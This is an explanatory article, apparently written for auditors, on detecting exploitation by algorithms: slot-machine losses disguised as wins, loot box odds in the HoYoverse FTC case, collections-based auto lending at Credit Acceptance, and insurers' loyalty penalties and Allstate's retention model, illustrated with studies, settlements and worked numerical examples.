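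Volatility makes it hard to learn the true cost from experience. The one-line player comes out ahead in roughly three hour-long sessions out of ten, often enough to remember some good nights. After a hundred such sessions, the average loss is 5,000 credits with a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the chance of being ahead is almost zero. Users need both the average loss and the chance of coming out ahead for a session of realistic length, because neither figure alone shows both how often they can expect to win and how much they can expect to lose.

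### Whether players recognise the losses

An operator can fairly point out that the machine displays both the stake and the payout, so any player could work out the difference. Several experiments, nearly all by the same group at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, have tested what players do instead.

In the 2010 study, students who had not played casino slots in the past year bet $3.75 a spin on a real Lobstermania machine, using the researchers' money. Electrodes on their fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Among the 40 students with usable recordings, disguised losses and wins produced responses of similar size, and both were larger than the response to full losses. But heart rate slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss. The study is decent evidence that a disguised loss is exciting. It can't show what the students believed, because someone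 can enjoy the lights while knowing they have lost.

Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, had 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue, each play 200 spins on a simulator with sound and 200 without. Each block contained 28 wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 full losses. Asked afterward on how many spins they had won more than they bet, the players answered, on average, 33 for the silent block and 36 for the block with sound. These are overestimates of 18% and 29%, according to Dixon and colleagues' erratum (2013), which corrects the 15% and 24% in the original paper.

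The effect is real but fairly small. A player who took every disguised loss for a win would have answered 56, so on average these gamblers were far from completely fooled. Sound accounts for three of the eight imaginary wins. The winning animations, which ran in both blocks, may explain some of the rest, as may ordinary errors of memory. Of the 91 players who stated a preference, 66 preferred the block with sound, so the jingles also give players something they like. In the University of Waterloo's *What does winning sound like to you?*, Dixon advises players to check their wallets after playing.

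If the celebration causes the mistake, changing it should reduce the mistake. In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015) divided 157 participants into three groups. According to *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), muting the jingle on disguised losses made little difference, but playing a rude noise after every loss, disguised or not, reduced the overestimates and helped more people label disguised losses correctly.

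Scarfe and colleagues' own experiments were less clear-cut. The researchers had 73 students play one game with the usual sounds and another with an unpleasant sound after both disguised and full losses. Each game had 27 real wins and 39 disguised losses in 200 spins.

| Average estimate of wins (true number: 27) | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sounds first | 50 | 38 |
| Unpleasant sounds first | 46 | 44 |

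The unpleasant sound lowered the estimates only for students who had just played the ordinary version, and they still guessed 11 too many. A second experiment, in which 70 students heard the unpleasant sound only after disguised losses, had much the same results. Players tend to pause longer before the next spin after a win. In both experiments, the unpleasant sound made the pauses after disguised losses less like those after small wins. Students who played the unpleasant version second enjoyed it less than the ordinary one, which gives operators a reason not to use it.

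All of these experiments kept the celebratory animations, so none tested the British requirement that online slots remove every celebratory effect from a net loss. That is a bigger change than muting the sound.

### From mistaken beliefs to money lost

An overestimate costs a player money only if it changes what they play or for how long. Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, studied the choice of game. They gave 33 students 100 spins to divide among four games and then asked which one they wanted to keep playing. Two games returned 115% over 100 spins and two returned 85%. In each pair, one game had 14 disguised losses and the other had none.

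| Game | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| 115% return, with disguised losses | 58% |
| 115% return, without | 24% |
| 85% return, with disguised losses | 15% |
| 85% return, without | 3% |

The preference for disguised losses was statistically significant only in the winning games. In the losing pair, five students chose the game with disguised losses and one chose the game without, too few to establish a preference, and the enjoyment ratings tended to favor the game without. No real machine returns 115% in the long run, so the clear result applies only to lucky sessions. Each game had 19 real wins, and the researchers had to make those wins larger in the games without disguised losses to keep the returns equal. The students may have been reacting partly to the difference in win size.

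Two other studies looked at how long people play. In one by Graydon and colleagues, summarised by Scarfe and colleagues, gamblers played 100 spins and could then continue as long as they liked. High-risk gamblers continued longest when the game had a moderate number of disguised losses, rather than few or many, so an auditor can't assume that more disguised losses always mean more play. Leino and colleagues (2016) used records from real gaming machines and found that players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after a full one. This evidence is valuable because the players were betting their own money. But a disguised loss also leaves a player with more credits than a full loss, which could explain some of the difference without any misperception.

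There is much less evidence on lasting harm. The Waterloo experiments described here took single sessions in which participants could not lose their own money, so they did not test whether disguised losses lead to debt or a gambling disorder over time. In the 2013 study, gamblers at moderate or high risk gave higher estimates of their wins than the others did, but overestimating may lead to gambling problems, gambling problems may lead people to overestimate, or something else may cause both. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review, found only 11 studies of disguised losses, nine of them Canadian, and could not pool the results because the methods differed so much.

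An auditor can count the disguised losses from the game itself, and the claim that many players misjudge their wins has reasonable support. Showing exploitation also requires evidence that the operator's takings depend on that mistake. Scarfe and colleagues leave open whether people would change how long they choose to play if the losses were no longer disguised, and an auditor would most want to see an experiment that tests this.

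### The price of a random prize

Some video games sell *loot boxes*, whose random contents the player sees only after paying real money. Because a loot box contains game items rather than cash, it has no return to player. An auditor can instead compute the expected cost of getting the item the player wants.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that HoYoverse, the maker of Genshin Impact, had agreed to pay $20 million to settle allegations that it had misled players about the odds and cost of prizes and had broken a children's privacy law. The game is free to play and has grossed more than $4 billion. Its most powerful characters, the five-star heroes, come almost entirely from loot boxes. No court ruled on the allegations, but anyone can check the arithmetic on the odds and cost of prizes.

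The first step is to work out the price of a box. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), a player uses dollars to buy Genesis Crystals, swaps these one for one for Primogems, and swaps 160 Primogems for a token that opens one box. Crystals come in six bundles, from 60 for $0.99 to 6,480 for $99.99. None of the bundles is a multiple of 160, so each either has too few crystals for a box or leaves some over. A box costs $2.66 with crystals from the $4.99 bundle, $2.42 from the $29.99 bundle and $2.47 from the $99.99 bundle, so the biggest bundle doesn't give the lowest price per box.

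The second step is the odds. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, explained them in a separate opinion on the case. In a typical promotion, writes Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, each box had a 0.3% chance of containing the featured hero. If that chance is p and never changes, the expected number of boxes is 1/p:

1 / 0.003 ≈ 333 boxes, and 333 × $2.42 ≈ $807.

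A player who spends $121 on 50 boxes has a 14% chance of getting the hero. This is consistent with the complaint's figure of "less than 15%", which ESRB's *A Kids Privacy Adventure* quotes.

The $807 is probably too high. According to the complaint, players typically need dozens to low hundreds of boxes, which suggests that the odds improve after a run of failures. If, for illustration, the game guaranteed the hero by the 180th box, the expected number of boxes would drop to (1 − 0.997¹⁸⁰) / 0.003 ≈ 139, and the expected cost to about $337. The chance per box is 0.3% in both calculations until the guarantee applies, so a player who knew only that number could not work out the expected cost. To calculate it, the auditor needs every rule that changes the odds.

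HoYoverse advertised a "massive drop-rate boost" and disclosed the odds behind two "Details" buttons. Ferguson writes that the first led to a figure of 50% for five-star items, which was the chance that a five-star prize would be the featured hero. The second led to a base probability of 0.6% for a five-star character, and only the next paragraph explained how the two figures were related. An auditor using a checklist could have marked the odds as disclosed, but Ferguson agreed with the other commissioners that the presentation misled players.

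He disagreed about the currencies, arguing that working out the price of a box takes the same simple arithmetic as comparing jars of peanut butter, and that the dollar prices of the bundles were on display. He has a point about a single box. But players wanted the hero, and its expected cost depends on the odds as well as the price, so someone who converted the currency correctly could still misjudge that cost by hundreds of dollars.

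Under the proposed order, HoYoverse would have to disclose its odds and exchange rates, let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and get a parent's consent before selling them to children under 16. The terms the FTC lists do not require the company to publish the expected cost of a featured hero, although it has everything it needs to calculate it.

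## Check what a credit score is built to predict

A lending model uses what a lender knows about an applicant to predict some quantity, called its *target*. The target may be whether the borrower will default or how much money the lender will eventually collect. These two targets lead to the same decision for most applicants, because people who keep up their payments also bring in the most money. But they can lead to opposite decisions about an applicant who will probably default, if the lender has arranged to make money anyway.

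### The usual checks

For a model that predicts default, accuracy means how well the scores separate borrowers who later default from those who don't. Suppose one cutoff flags 70% of future defaulters and 20% of everyone else, a gap of 50 percentage points. If no other cutoff gives a wider gap, the model has a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic of 0.5. Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

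A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual default rates. For example, if it gives a group of applicants a 20% risk of default, about 20% of them default. A model can rank applicants well and still underestimate everyone's risk.

Lenders in the US also check for discrimination. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how they do it. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team. Practices varied a good deal, but a model that decides who gets a loan, or at what price, typically goes through these steps:

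1. The team reviews the inputs. It rules out protected characteristics such as race, looks for variables that stand in for them, and considers whether the rest have an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.
2. The team tests for *disparate impact*, a worse result for a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. If a model approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 0.8. Lenders often have no record of an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and location.
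3. If the gap is large enough, the team searches for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap.

The quality of that search depends heavily on the lender. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model, a method that one engineer said no longer works. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best. Many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build the models, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer recalled that modelers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

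Executives can also reject the alternative. One vendor described modelers who would not accept a KS of 0.49 instead of 0.5, although the same lenders might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. The benchmark is also a weak point. A lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate and treated the model as low risk if it did not widen the gap. Historical default rates partly reflect the loans each group received, so a lender that had always given one group worse loans could pass this test.

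The legal basis for disparate impact testing has weakened. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in credit, and Regulation B implements it. Black and colleagues note that the CFPB has finalized a rule removing disparate impact liability from Regulation B. The rule does not settle whether the act itself prohibits disparate impact, and courts have consistently found that it does. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also prohibits it, and deliberate discrimination remains illegal under both acts. A lender that stops testing could therefore still lose a lawsuit. But the people interviewed, who spoke before the rule, said regulators' examinations motivated them far more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". If examiners lose interest, some lenders will probably test less.

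None of these checks covers the choice of what to predict. Accuracy and calibration tests compare predictions with whatever outcome the lender chose to record. The input review covers the data the model uses, and the disparate impact test compares groups. The search for alternatives normally compares models that predict the same outcome.

Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that once a plaintiff has shown a significant disparity between groups, the lender must justify the practice, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. The lender might then have to explain why money taken from a defaulter's wages counts as creditworthiness. A lender that treats every group equally badly doesn't have to explain this, because there is no disparity for a plaintiff to show.

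### A profitable loan to a borrower who fails

In an invented example, a dealer sells a used car on a contract that states $10,000 financed at 24% a year over 48 months. The payments are $326 a month, or about $15,650 in total. A lender buys the contract from the dealer for $7,000 and collects whatever the borrower pays from then on. Its model predicts that it will collect $9,500, and the prediction is correct:

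| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| 17 monthly payments | $5,500 |
| Sale of the car after repossession | $2,500 |
| Money taken from the borrower's wages by court order | $1,500 |
| **Total collected** | **$9,500** |
| Paid to the dealer | $7,000 |
| **Lender's gain, before running costs** | **$2,500** |

The borrower has paid $7,000 for about a year and a half with a car, no longer has the car, and still owes about $3,500 before further interest and fees.

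A model that predicted full repayment would give this applicant a low score. A lender that required, say, an 80% chance of full repayment would refuse the loan or suggest a cheaper car. The lender with the collections model approves the loan. Both models can be accurate and calibrated, use only permitted inputs and treat every group alike.

This result depends on the discount as well as the target. If the lender had paid the dealer the full $10,000, the same prediction of $9,500 would mean a $500 loss, and the lender would turn the applicant down. An ordinary lender that pays out the full principal therefore has a reason to avoid borrowers who will fail to repay. The discount removes that reason because the lender sets the dealer's payment after seeing the prediction. A worse forecast lowers the payment, so almost any borrower is profitable at some price. A more accurate model would help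 the lender set that price but would not help the borrower.

An auditor therefore needs the exact definition of the target, including which receipts count and for how long, and the rule that turns the prediction into a decision. To see how much the lender relies on default, the auditor can recalculate the forecast with receipts after default set to zero. For this loan, the forecast falls to $5,500, and the lender would no longer pay $7,000 for it. The recalculation identifies loans to look at more closely, but it doesn't prove exploitation, since any lender that takes a car or a house as security counts on selling it if necessary.

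The forecast is also an average over similar applicants, and different groups can have the same average. In one group, nearly everyone might fail the way this borrower did. In another, 30 out of 100 might pay the full $15,650, while the other 70 stop after ten payments and bring in about $6,860 each, including the sale of the car and money from wages. The average is again about $9,500, but in the second group the lender loses $140 on each borrower who fails and profits from those who pay. The collections model doesn't distinguish between these groups, so the auditor should ask for the lender's gain on repaid and failed loans separately.

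### Credit Acceptance

Credit Acceptance Corporation finances used cars for people with poor credit. In January 2023 the CFPB and New York's attorney general sued it over loans to about 1.9 million people, according to Mother Jones' *New York Teams Up With the Feds to Sue Subprime Auto King* (2023). Credit Slips' *Massachusetts Throws in the Towel with Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2021) describes an earlier Massachusetts lawsuit over similar practices, which alleged that the company funded loans without regard to whether borrowers could repay.

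Orrick's *CFPB and New York say auto lender misled consumers* (2023) summarizes the central allegation that Credit Acceptance based its payment to the dealer on how much it expected to collect over the life of the loan, without considering whether the borrower could afford it. According to the complaint, the company expected to collect 64% of what borrowers owed nationally and 66% in New York, counting repossessions and late fees. On 39% of loans nationally and about 25% in New York, it allegedly expected to collect less than the amount financed. *CFA Files Amicus Brief Supporting CFPB Enforcement Action against Credit Acceptance Corporation* describes a brief in which the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, supported the suit and called this a "designed to fail" model.

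Auto Remarketing's *Credit Acceptance responds to suit by CFPB & NY AG* quotes Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director at the time, as saying that the company's own systems predicted that borrowers couldn't afford these loans. Strictly, the systems predicted dollars collected, so the 39% figure needs careful reading. A forecast below the principal is good evidence that many borrowers in the group will fail to repay, but it does not show how many. The plaintiffs also argued that dealers inflated the principal, which would make a shortfall more likely. To find out whether the lender expected to profit, an auditor would instead compare the forecast with what the lender paid the dealer.

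One loan from the complaint shows the gap between the two. A borrower called Ms. B in the court papers bought a 2009 Pontiac for $8,195 and a service contract for $1,631. After taxes, fees and a down payment, she financed $8,292 at 23.99% over 51 months, and Credit Acceptance initially paid the dealer $5,614. The plaintiffs treated the $2,678 difference as a hidden finance charge. If they were right that the true amount of credit was $5,614, her payments of about $261 a month would amount to an interest rate of roughly 48%.

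Credit Acceptance (2023) moved to dismiss the case, arguing that dealers negotiate prices with buyers and that the company has no contact with a buyer until the contract is signed. The complaint did not identify any dealer that had charged a cash customer less for a similar car. The company also argued that, under federal disclosure rules, a discount on a contract is not a finance charge unless the dealer separately imposes it on the buyer. Without evidence of a lower cash price, it said, the plaintiffs had shown at most a bad bargain. The form that Ms. B signed also stated that the dealer had not raised the price because she was buying on credit.

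The company described its score as an estimate of net collections from all sources, based on past contracts with similar characteristics. According to the motion, the score sets the payment to the dealer, but not the contract terms or whether the company approves an applicant. The company also said that it verified applicants' income and capped their payments at a share of that income. It added that no law required auto lenders to assess borrowers' ability to repay, although mortgage and credit card lenders must do so.

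These may be good legal arguments, but they do not resolve an auditor's question about the objective. If the score has no role in approval, a forecast that the borrower will fail to repay does not stop the loan. It only reduces what the dealer receives, so the dealer has a reason to make up the difference through a higher price or an add-on. A cap on payments relative to income offers some protection, but it does not account for rent or other debts.

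The company's best argument is that without access to credit, millions of Americans could not buy the cars they need to get to work. In the invented group where 30 out of 100 borrowers repay in full, a lender that refused all 100 would leave those 30 without a car they could have kept. For some of the other 70, even ten months of driving to a job may be worth a lot. Still, needing a car explains why someone would accept an expensive loan, but doesn't justify withholding a forecast that the loan is likely to fail. To weigh the argument, an auditor would need to know how many borrowers at each score finished paying and kept the car, and what the others would have done without the loan.

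### What the settlement changed

The CFPB asked to withdraw from the case on 24 April 2025, and the court agreed five days later, but New York continued the suit. On 17 September 2026 Credit Acceptance settled with 40 states and Washington, DC, which also ended the New York suit, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026). The attorneys general alleged that the company knew or should have known that borrowers could not afford many of its low-score loans. The company denied wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish whether the allegation is true.

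The published totals differ because they count different things. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Settlement with Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2026) gives $694 million, the relief for consumers. Law360's *Auto Lender OKs $709.5M Multistate Deal Over Subprime Loans* adds the payment to the states:

| Part of the settlement | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash for borrowers | 60 |
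| Debt relief where the company has repossessed the car | 388 |
| Debt relief where the borrower still has the car | 246 |
| **Relief for consumers** | **694** |
| Payment to the states | 15.5 |
| **Total** | **709.5** |

Connecticut rounds the last payment down to $15 million, and Reuters rounds the total up to $710 million. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Credit Acceptance Corporation to pay $75 million, forgive $630 million* (2026) separates the company's $75.5 million in payments from the debt it forgives. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement with Subprime Auto Lender* (2026) lists 39 states and Washington, DC, and New York brings the number of states to 40.

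Most of the money is forgiven debt, which costs the company less than its face value if it didn't expect to collect much of it. Just over 55,000 borrowers receive relief, averaging about $11,500 each. If the complaint's 39% applied to all 1.9 million loans, about 740,000 had forecasts below the amount financed. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the relief clearly reaches only a small share of the loans the plaintiffs criticized.

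The rules for future loans matter more to an auditor. Borrowers must receive warnings about the risk of default and information on the car's value before they sign. For certain risky loans made since December 2025, the company must waive 95% of the debt if the borrower defaults within 12 or 18 months, and it may not sue for the rest or sell the debt. This obligation runs for five years from 2 November 2026. For seven years, car prices for certain borrowers may not exceed 109% of retail book value. The company must also stop dealers from raising prices because of a buyer's credit. According to a critique on JD Supra, the complaint acknowledged that the company already had a cap of 115% of the highest book value from January 2019.

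The terms that the attorneys general announced include a debt waiver that lowers the lender's gain from some failed loans, but none of them changes what the score predicts, bars the company from using the score to set dealer payments, or requires the company to refuse a loan with a low forecast. Suppose the waiver covered the invented borrower who stopped after 17 payments, and the lender could still sell the car. The lender could then claim only $250 of the roughly $5,000 the borrower still owed after the sale. Total collections would fall from $9,500 to about $8,250, and the lender's gain from $2,500 to $1,250. The loan would still be profitable, and the lender could recover the lost $1,250 by cutting its payment to the dealer to $5,750, if the dealer accepted. A borrower who failed much earlier would probably cost the lender money, so the waiver does discourage loans that fail fast, but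 it has no effect on a loan that fails in the twentieth month.

The warnings could also provide the evidence needed to test for exploitation. If many applicants decline the loan once they learn their risk of default, the earlier loans depended partly on borrowers not knowing that risk. If nearly all still sign, they may value the car enough to accept the risk, or they may have no better way to get one.

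### When the target is only a poor proxy

An algorithm made well known by research published in 2019 also had the wrong target. It picked patients for extra care by their predicted spending. Of two equally sick patients, one might see specialists and cost $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. An accurate cost model ranks the first patient higher, so the extra care goes to the person who already receives more.

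A health system that wants to help its sickest patients can do so better by switching its target from spending to a measure of illness. The invented lender, however, would give up $2,500 on each loan like the one in the example if it switched to predicting full repayment. An auditor can rerun past decisions with the better target to estimate how much the operator would lose by switching. A large loss suggests that the operator's interests conflict with those of its users, while a small one suggests a measurement problem.

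The answer depends on the operator's actual purpose. If a health system ran its program mainly to cut spending, cost would be a good target, and the disagreement would be about the purpose. The health-cost case also produced a gap between racial groups that researchers could investigate. A lender that profits from failing borrowers of every race may leave no such gap.

### What profit data can show

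Lenders' profits can also be used to check a model. Coots and colleagues used them to look for discrimination in 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large online platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly and aims for the same return from everyone, loans to each group should be about equally profitable. If loans to one group are more profitable, that group is probably paying too much for its level of risk.

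The study measured profit by the internal rate of return, the interest rate r at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent:

amount lent = Σ repayment in month t / (1 + r)^t

The researchers added up the repayments for each group, solved for r and converted it to an annual rate. They needed only the repayment records and estimates of each borrower's race and gender, so the method is practical for an auditor who cannot see the model.

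Default rates would be a less reliable guide. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most accepted applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both. If interest rates match each borrower's risk, the returns from the two groups should still be similar.

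Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Coots and colleagues conclude that Black borrowers and men received relatively favorable prices for their risk.

The researchers tested other explanations. The platform did not intend to earn lower returns from these groups. It sought higher returns on riskier loans, and its target returns for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest. Differences in how groups shop for loans did not explain the gaps either. The most likely cause was poor calibration. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. The platform's actual prices were consistent with this,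 since Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at the same interest rate.

Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but US law prohibits this. By the study's estimates, the change would also lower approval rates for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their interest rates by 0.8 points. The study covers one lender and relies on estimated demographics. It also can't detect a lender that rejects qualified minority applicants but gives fair prices to those it accepts.

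This method is a good check on discrimination but a much weaker check on harm. A "favorable" price here means a low price relative to risk, and a borrower who defaults on a favorably priced loan may still be worse off for having taken it. Equal returns don't show that the loans are good for anyone, because a lender that overcharged every group by the same amount would pass the test.

High returns are also ambiguous, because a lender can earn them whether or not the borrower keeps the car. Suppose the invented lender sells the car three months after the seventeenth payment and collects the $1,500 from wages in months 24 to 35. Its return on the failed loan is about 30% a year. If the borrower had made all 48 payments and kept the car, the return would have been about 59%. Both figures are far above the online platform's.

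An auditor can learn more from the same repayment records by separating the money by source. Scheduled payments, late fees, sales of repossessed cars and garnished wages all count toward the lender's return, but only scheduled payments come from a loan that is going to plan. An auditor who also knows which borrowers kept their cars can calculate the return on the failed loans alone. If that return is high, the lender has little financial reason to avoid making such loans.

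## Check what a price rule maximises

Sellers use predictions to decide how much to charge. An insurer, for example, predicts what each customer will cost in claims, and an auditor can compare that prediction with actual claims. But the insurer can also predict which customers are unlikely to leave, and charge them more. The industry calls setting prices by customers' likely responses *price optimization*. The extra amount that existing customers pay as a result is a *loyalty penalty*.

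### Two customers with the same cost

In an invented example, Anna and Ben each cost their insurer £300 a year, including expenses. The insurer adds a margin of m pounds to this cost to set the renewal price. Anna compares quotes, so her chance of renewing is 1 − m/100. Ben rarely checks, so his chance is 1 − m/400. Anna is certain to leave once the margin reaches £100, but Ben is not certain to leave until it reaches £400.

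The insurer's expected profit is the margin times the chance of renewal:

m × (1 − m/k), where k is 100 for Anna and 400 for Ben.

A higher margin earns more from a customer who stays but makes the customer less likely to stay. Expected profit peaks when the margin m is k/2, where k is the margin at which the customer would certainly leave.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the insurer | £300 | £300 |
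| Most profitable margin | £50 | £200 |
| Renewal price | £350 | £500 |
| Chance of renewal at that price | 50% | 50% |
| Expected profit | £25 | £100 |

This rule would pass an audit of risk accuracy, because both customers cost £300. The renewal predictions are accurate too. The rule uses no protected trait, and if every demographic group has the same mix of Annas and Bens, a comparison of average prices across groups, like the one in fair lending tests, would find no gap. Even the renewal rates look normal, because the insurer has raised Ben's price until he is as likely to leave as Anna.

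An auditor can expose the rule by asking whether a customer's price would change if their cost stayed the same and only their chance of leaving changed. To test this, the auditor reruns the quotes with the same renewal curve for everyone. With Anna's curve, Ben's price falls from £500 to £350, so £150 of his original price comes from the prediction that he will stay. A more accurate renewal model would not help Ben, who would have paid only £400 if the insurer had wrongly put his k at 200.

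The curve doesn't show why Ben stays. He may like how the insurer handles claims and be willing to pay £500 knowing that others pay £350. Or he may assume that his renewal quote is competitive, in which case the insurer's gain depends on his mistake. Showing him the price for a new customer with the same risk would help distinguish between these reasons.

### What British insurers did

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, found similar calculations in home and motor insurance. Its *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) breaks the price into expected claims, the firm's expenses and a margin. Only one firm in the sample applied the same margin to all its business. Most firms used models of how likely customers were to buy, renew or take add-ons.

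The firms' pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 factors. Some, such as a customer's browser type or where they shopped, had no obvious connection to risk. Others, such as age or having a smoke detector, helped to estimate claims but could also help to set the margin. To judge a price rule, an auditor therefore needs to know which part of the price each factor affects, not just which factors the rule uses.

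New customers typically got low prices, sometimes below cost. Insurers recovered the discount by raising the price at renewal, and many kept raising it afterward, a practice known as *price walking*. The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion, about £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk. Some of them had been with their insurer for less than four years, so length of stay only partly explained the high prices.

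There is decent evidence that misunderstanding contributed. People with high premiums were less likely to understand insurance or how renewing affected their price. Many believed their renewal price was competitive, according to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*. In the FCA's consumer research, one in three people who paid high prices had at least one sign of vulnerability, such as little money to fall back on.

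The insurers' total profits would not have revealed this. Oxera, an economics consultancy, noted in response to the interim report that there was no evidence of excessive profits. A loyalty penalty can exist without them, because competition for new customers can lead insurers to spend much of the money from loyal ones on introductory discounts and marketing. The FCA estimated the cost of attracting new business at £2.3 billion a year.

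### What the ban changed

Since 1 January 2022, British home and motor insurers may not quote a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. The FCA wanted to end a system in which people had to switch every year to avoid paying for their loyalty. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared prices before and after the ban:

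| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

After the ban, the price gap between existing and new home insurance customers fell from £95 to £49. In motor insurance, new customers paid £21 more than existing ones before the ban and £109 more after it. The evaluation counts both changes as successes. Long-standing motor customers tend to be lower risks, so insurers earned a higher margin from them when they paid almost as much as new customers. An auditor who compared only prices would have seen almost no loyalty penalty in motor insurance before the ban and might have concluded that the ban had failed.

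These averages also reflect inflation and rising claims. To isolate the effect of the ban, the evaluation compared groups of policies whose prices insurers had walked with groups whose prices they hadn't. It found that the ban lowered motor prices by £6.63 a policy (range £0.68 to £12.59), a little over 1% of the average price. It found no statistically significant effect on home prices.

The estimated saving for motorists is £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £4.2 billion in total. The regulator was evaluating its own rule, but a central estimate this far below the forecast gives little reason to suspect bias in the rule's favour.

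The ban therefore seems to have shifted costs between customers more than it reduced them. New customers lost many of their cheap deals. Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the people who lost out were practiced bargain hunters or poorer households that depended on low introductory prices. The evidence on quality was mixed. Average payouts were stable, for example, but drivers faced a higher compulsory excess, the part of a claim they must pay themselves.

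Insurers may still use different margins for different kinds of customer, as long as renewing customers pay no more than equivalent new ones. If new customers like Ben don't compare prices either, the insurer can quote £500 to all of them. People who choose a policy for reasons other than price are also more likely to renew, so average margins can rise with length of stay without breaching the ban. The ban limits one use of price optimization, but the insurer can still maximize the same quantity.

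### When different prices help customers

Economists often defend price discrimination, or charging people different prices, because it can bring in customers whom a single price would exclude. Suppose the insurer had one Anna and one Ben and had to charge them the same price. The best price that might keep both is £380, which would earn the insurer an expected £80. If it charged £500 instead, it would lose Anna but expect to earn £100 from Ben, so it would choose the higher price. Anna would lose her £350 policy, and Ben would pay no less than before.

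With three Annas for every Ben, the most profitable single price is about £362. Each Anna would pay £12 more, and each Ben would pay £138 less. The effect of banning price discrimination therefore depends on the mix of customers as well as on the seller's objective.

Price discrimination can also intensify competition, because firms can offer lower prices to customers who are willing to switch while charging others the same as before. The FCA accepted that price discrimination can raise or lower average prices, depending on its type. In British motor insurance, the small fall in prices after the ban suggests that price walking had been raising the average slightly. The evaluation doesn't settle whether it raised or lowered average prices in home insurance.

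The defense is strongest when people pay more because they value the product more or can better afford it, and much weaker when they pay more because they wrongly think the price is competitive. It also fails as an argument about affordability if poorer people pay the higher margins. The FCA found that customers with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins on combined buildings and contents insurance.

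When insurers compete for switchers, they spend money on marketing, and customers spend time finding a new policy every year. This competition protects customers only if rivals set their prices independently, which they may not do if they share pricing software. Car insurance is a hard case because the law usually requires it, so a driver who finds every quote too expensive can't just go without.

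### Allstate's plan for Maryland

Nearly every US state requires insurance premiums to reflect the cost of claims plus overhead, according to The Markup (2020), a news organization that investigated the insurer Allstate with Consumer Reports. In 2013 Allstate told Maryland's regulators that a new risk model showed nearly all of its 93,000 customers there were paying the wrong premium. It proposed using an algorithm with dozens of variables to move premiums partway toward the correct amounts, rather than all the way at once. Allstate said this "retention model" would limit cancellations by customers shocked by a sudden increase.

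The regulators asked for more information, and Allstate supplied figures for each customer. These let the journalists compare the proposed changes with what the company's own risk model implied:

| Driver | Six-month premium | Change to match risk | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 42 | $3,611 | +$1,165 | +$706 |
| Woman, 42 | $1,885 | +$1,167 | +$86 |
| Woman, 45 | $1,500 | −$807 | −$3 |
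| Man, 36 | over $7,500 | −$3,772 | −$26 |

Among customers due an increase, those already paying about $1,900 or more faced rises of up to 20%, while those paying less faced rises of up to about 5%. No one would get a cut of more than half a percent. The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. In a separate account of its method, The Markup (2020) reported that the largest increases fell disproportionately on middle-aged people, men, and residents of communities that were more than 75% nonwhite.

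The two 42-year-olds show why the baseline matters. Both would still have paid less than their risk implied, the first by about $460 and the second by about $1,080. The first woman would have got a worse deal than the second, but the drivers paying too much would have been those due a price cut, who would have lost more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

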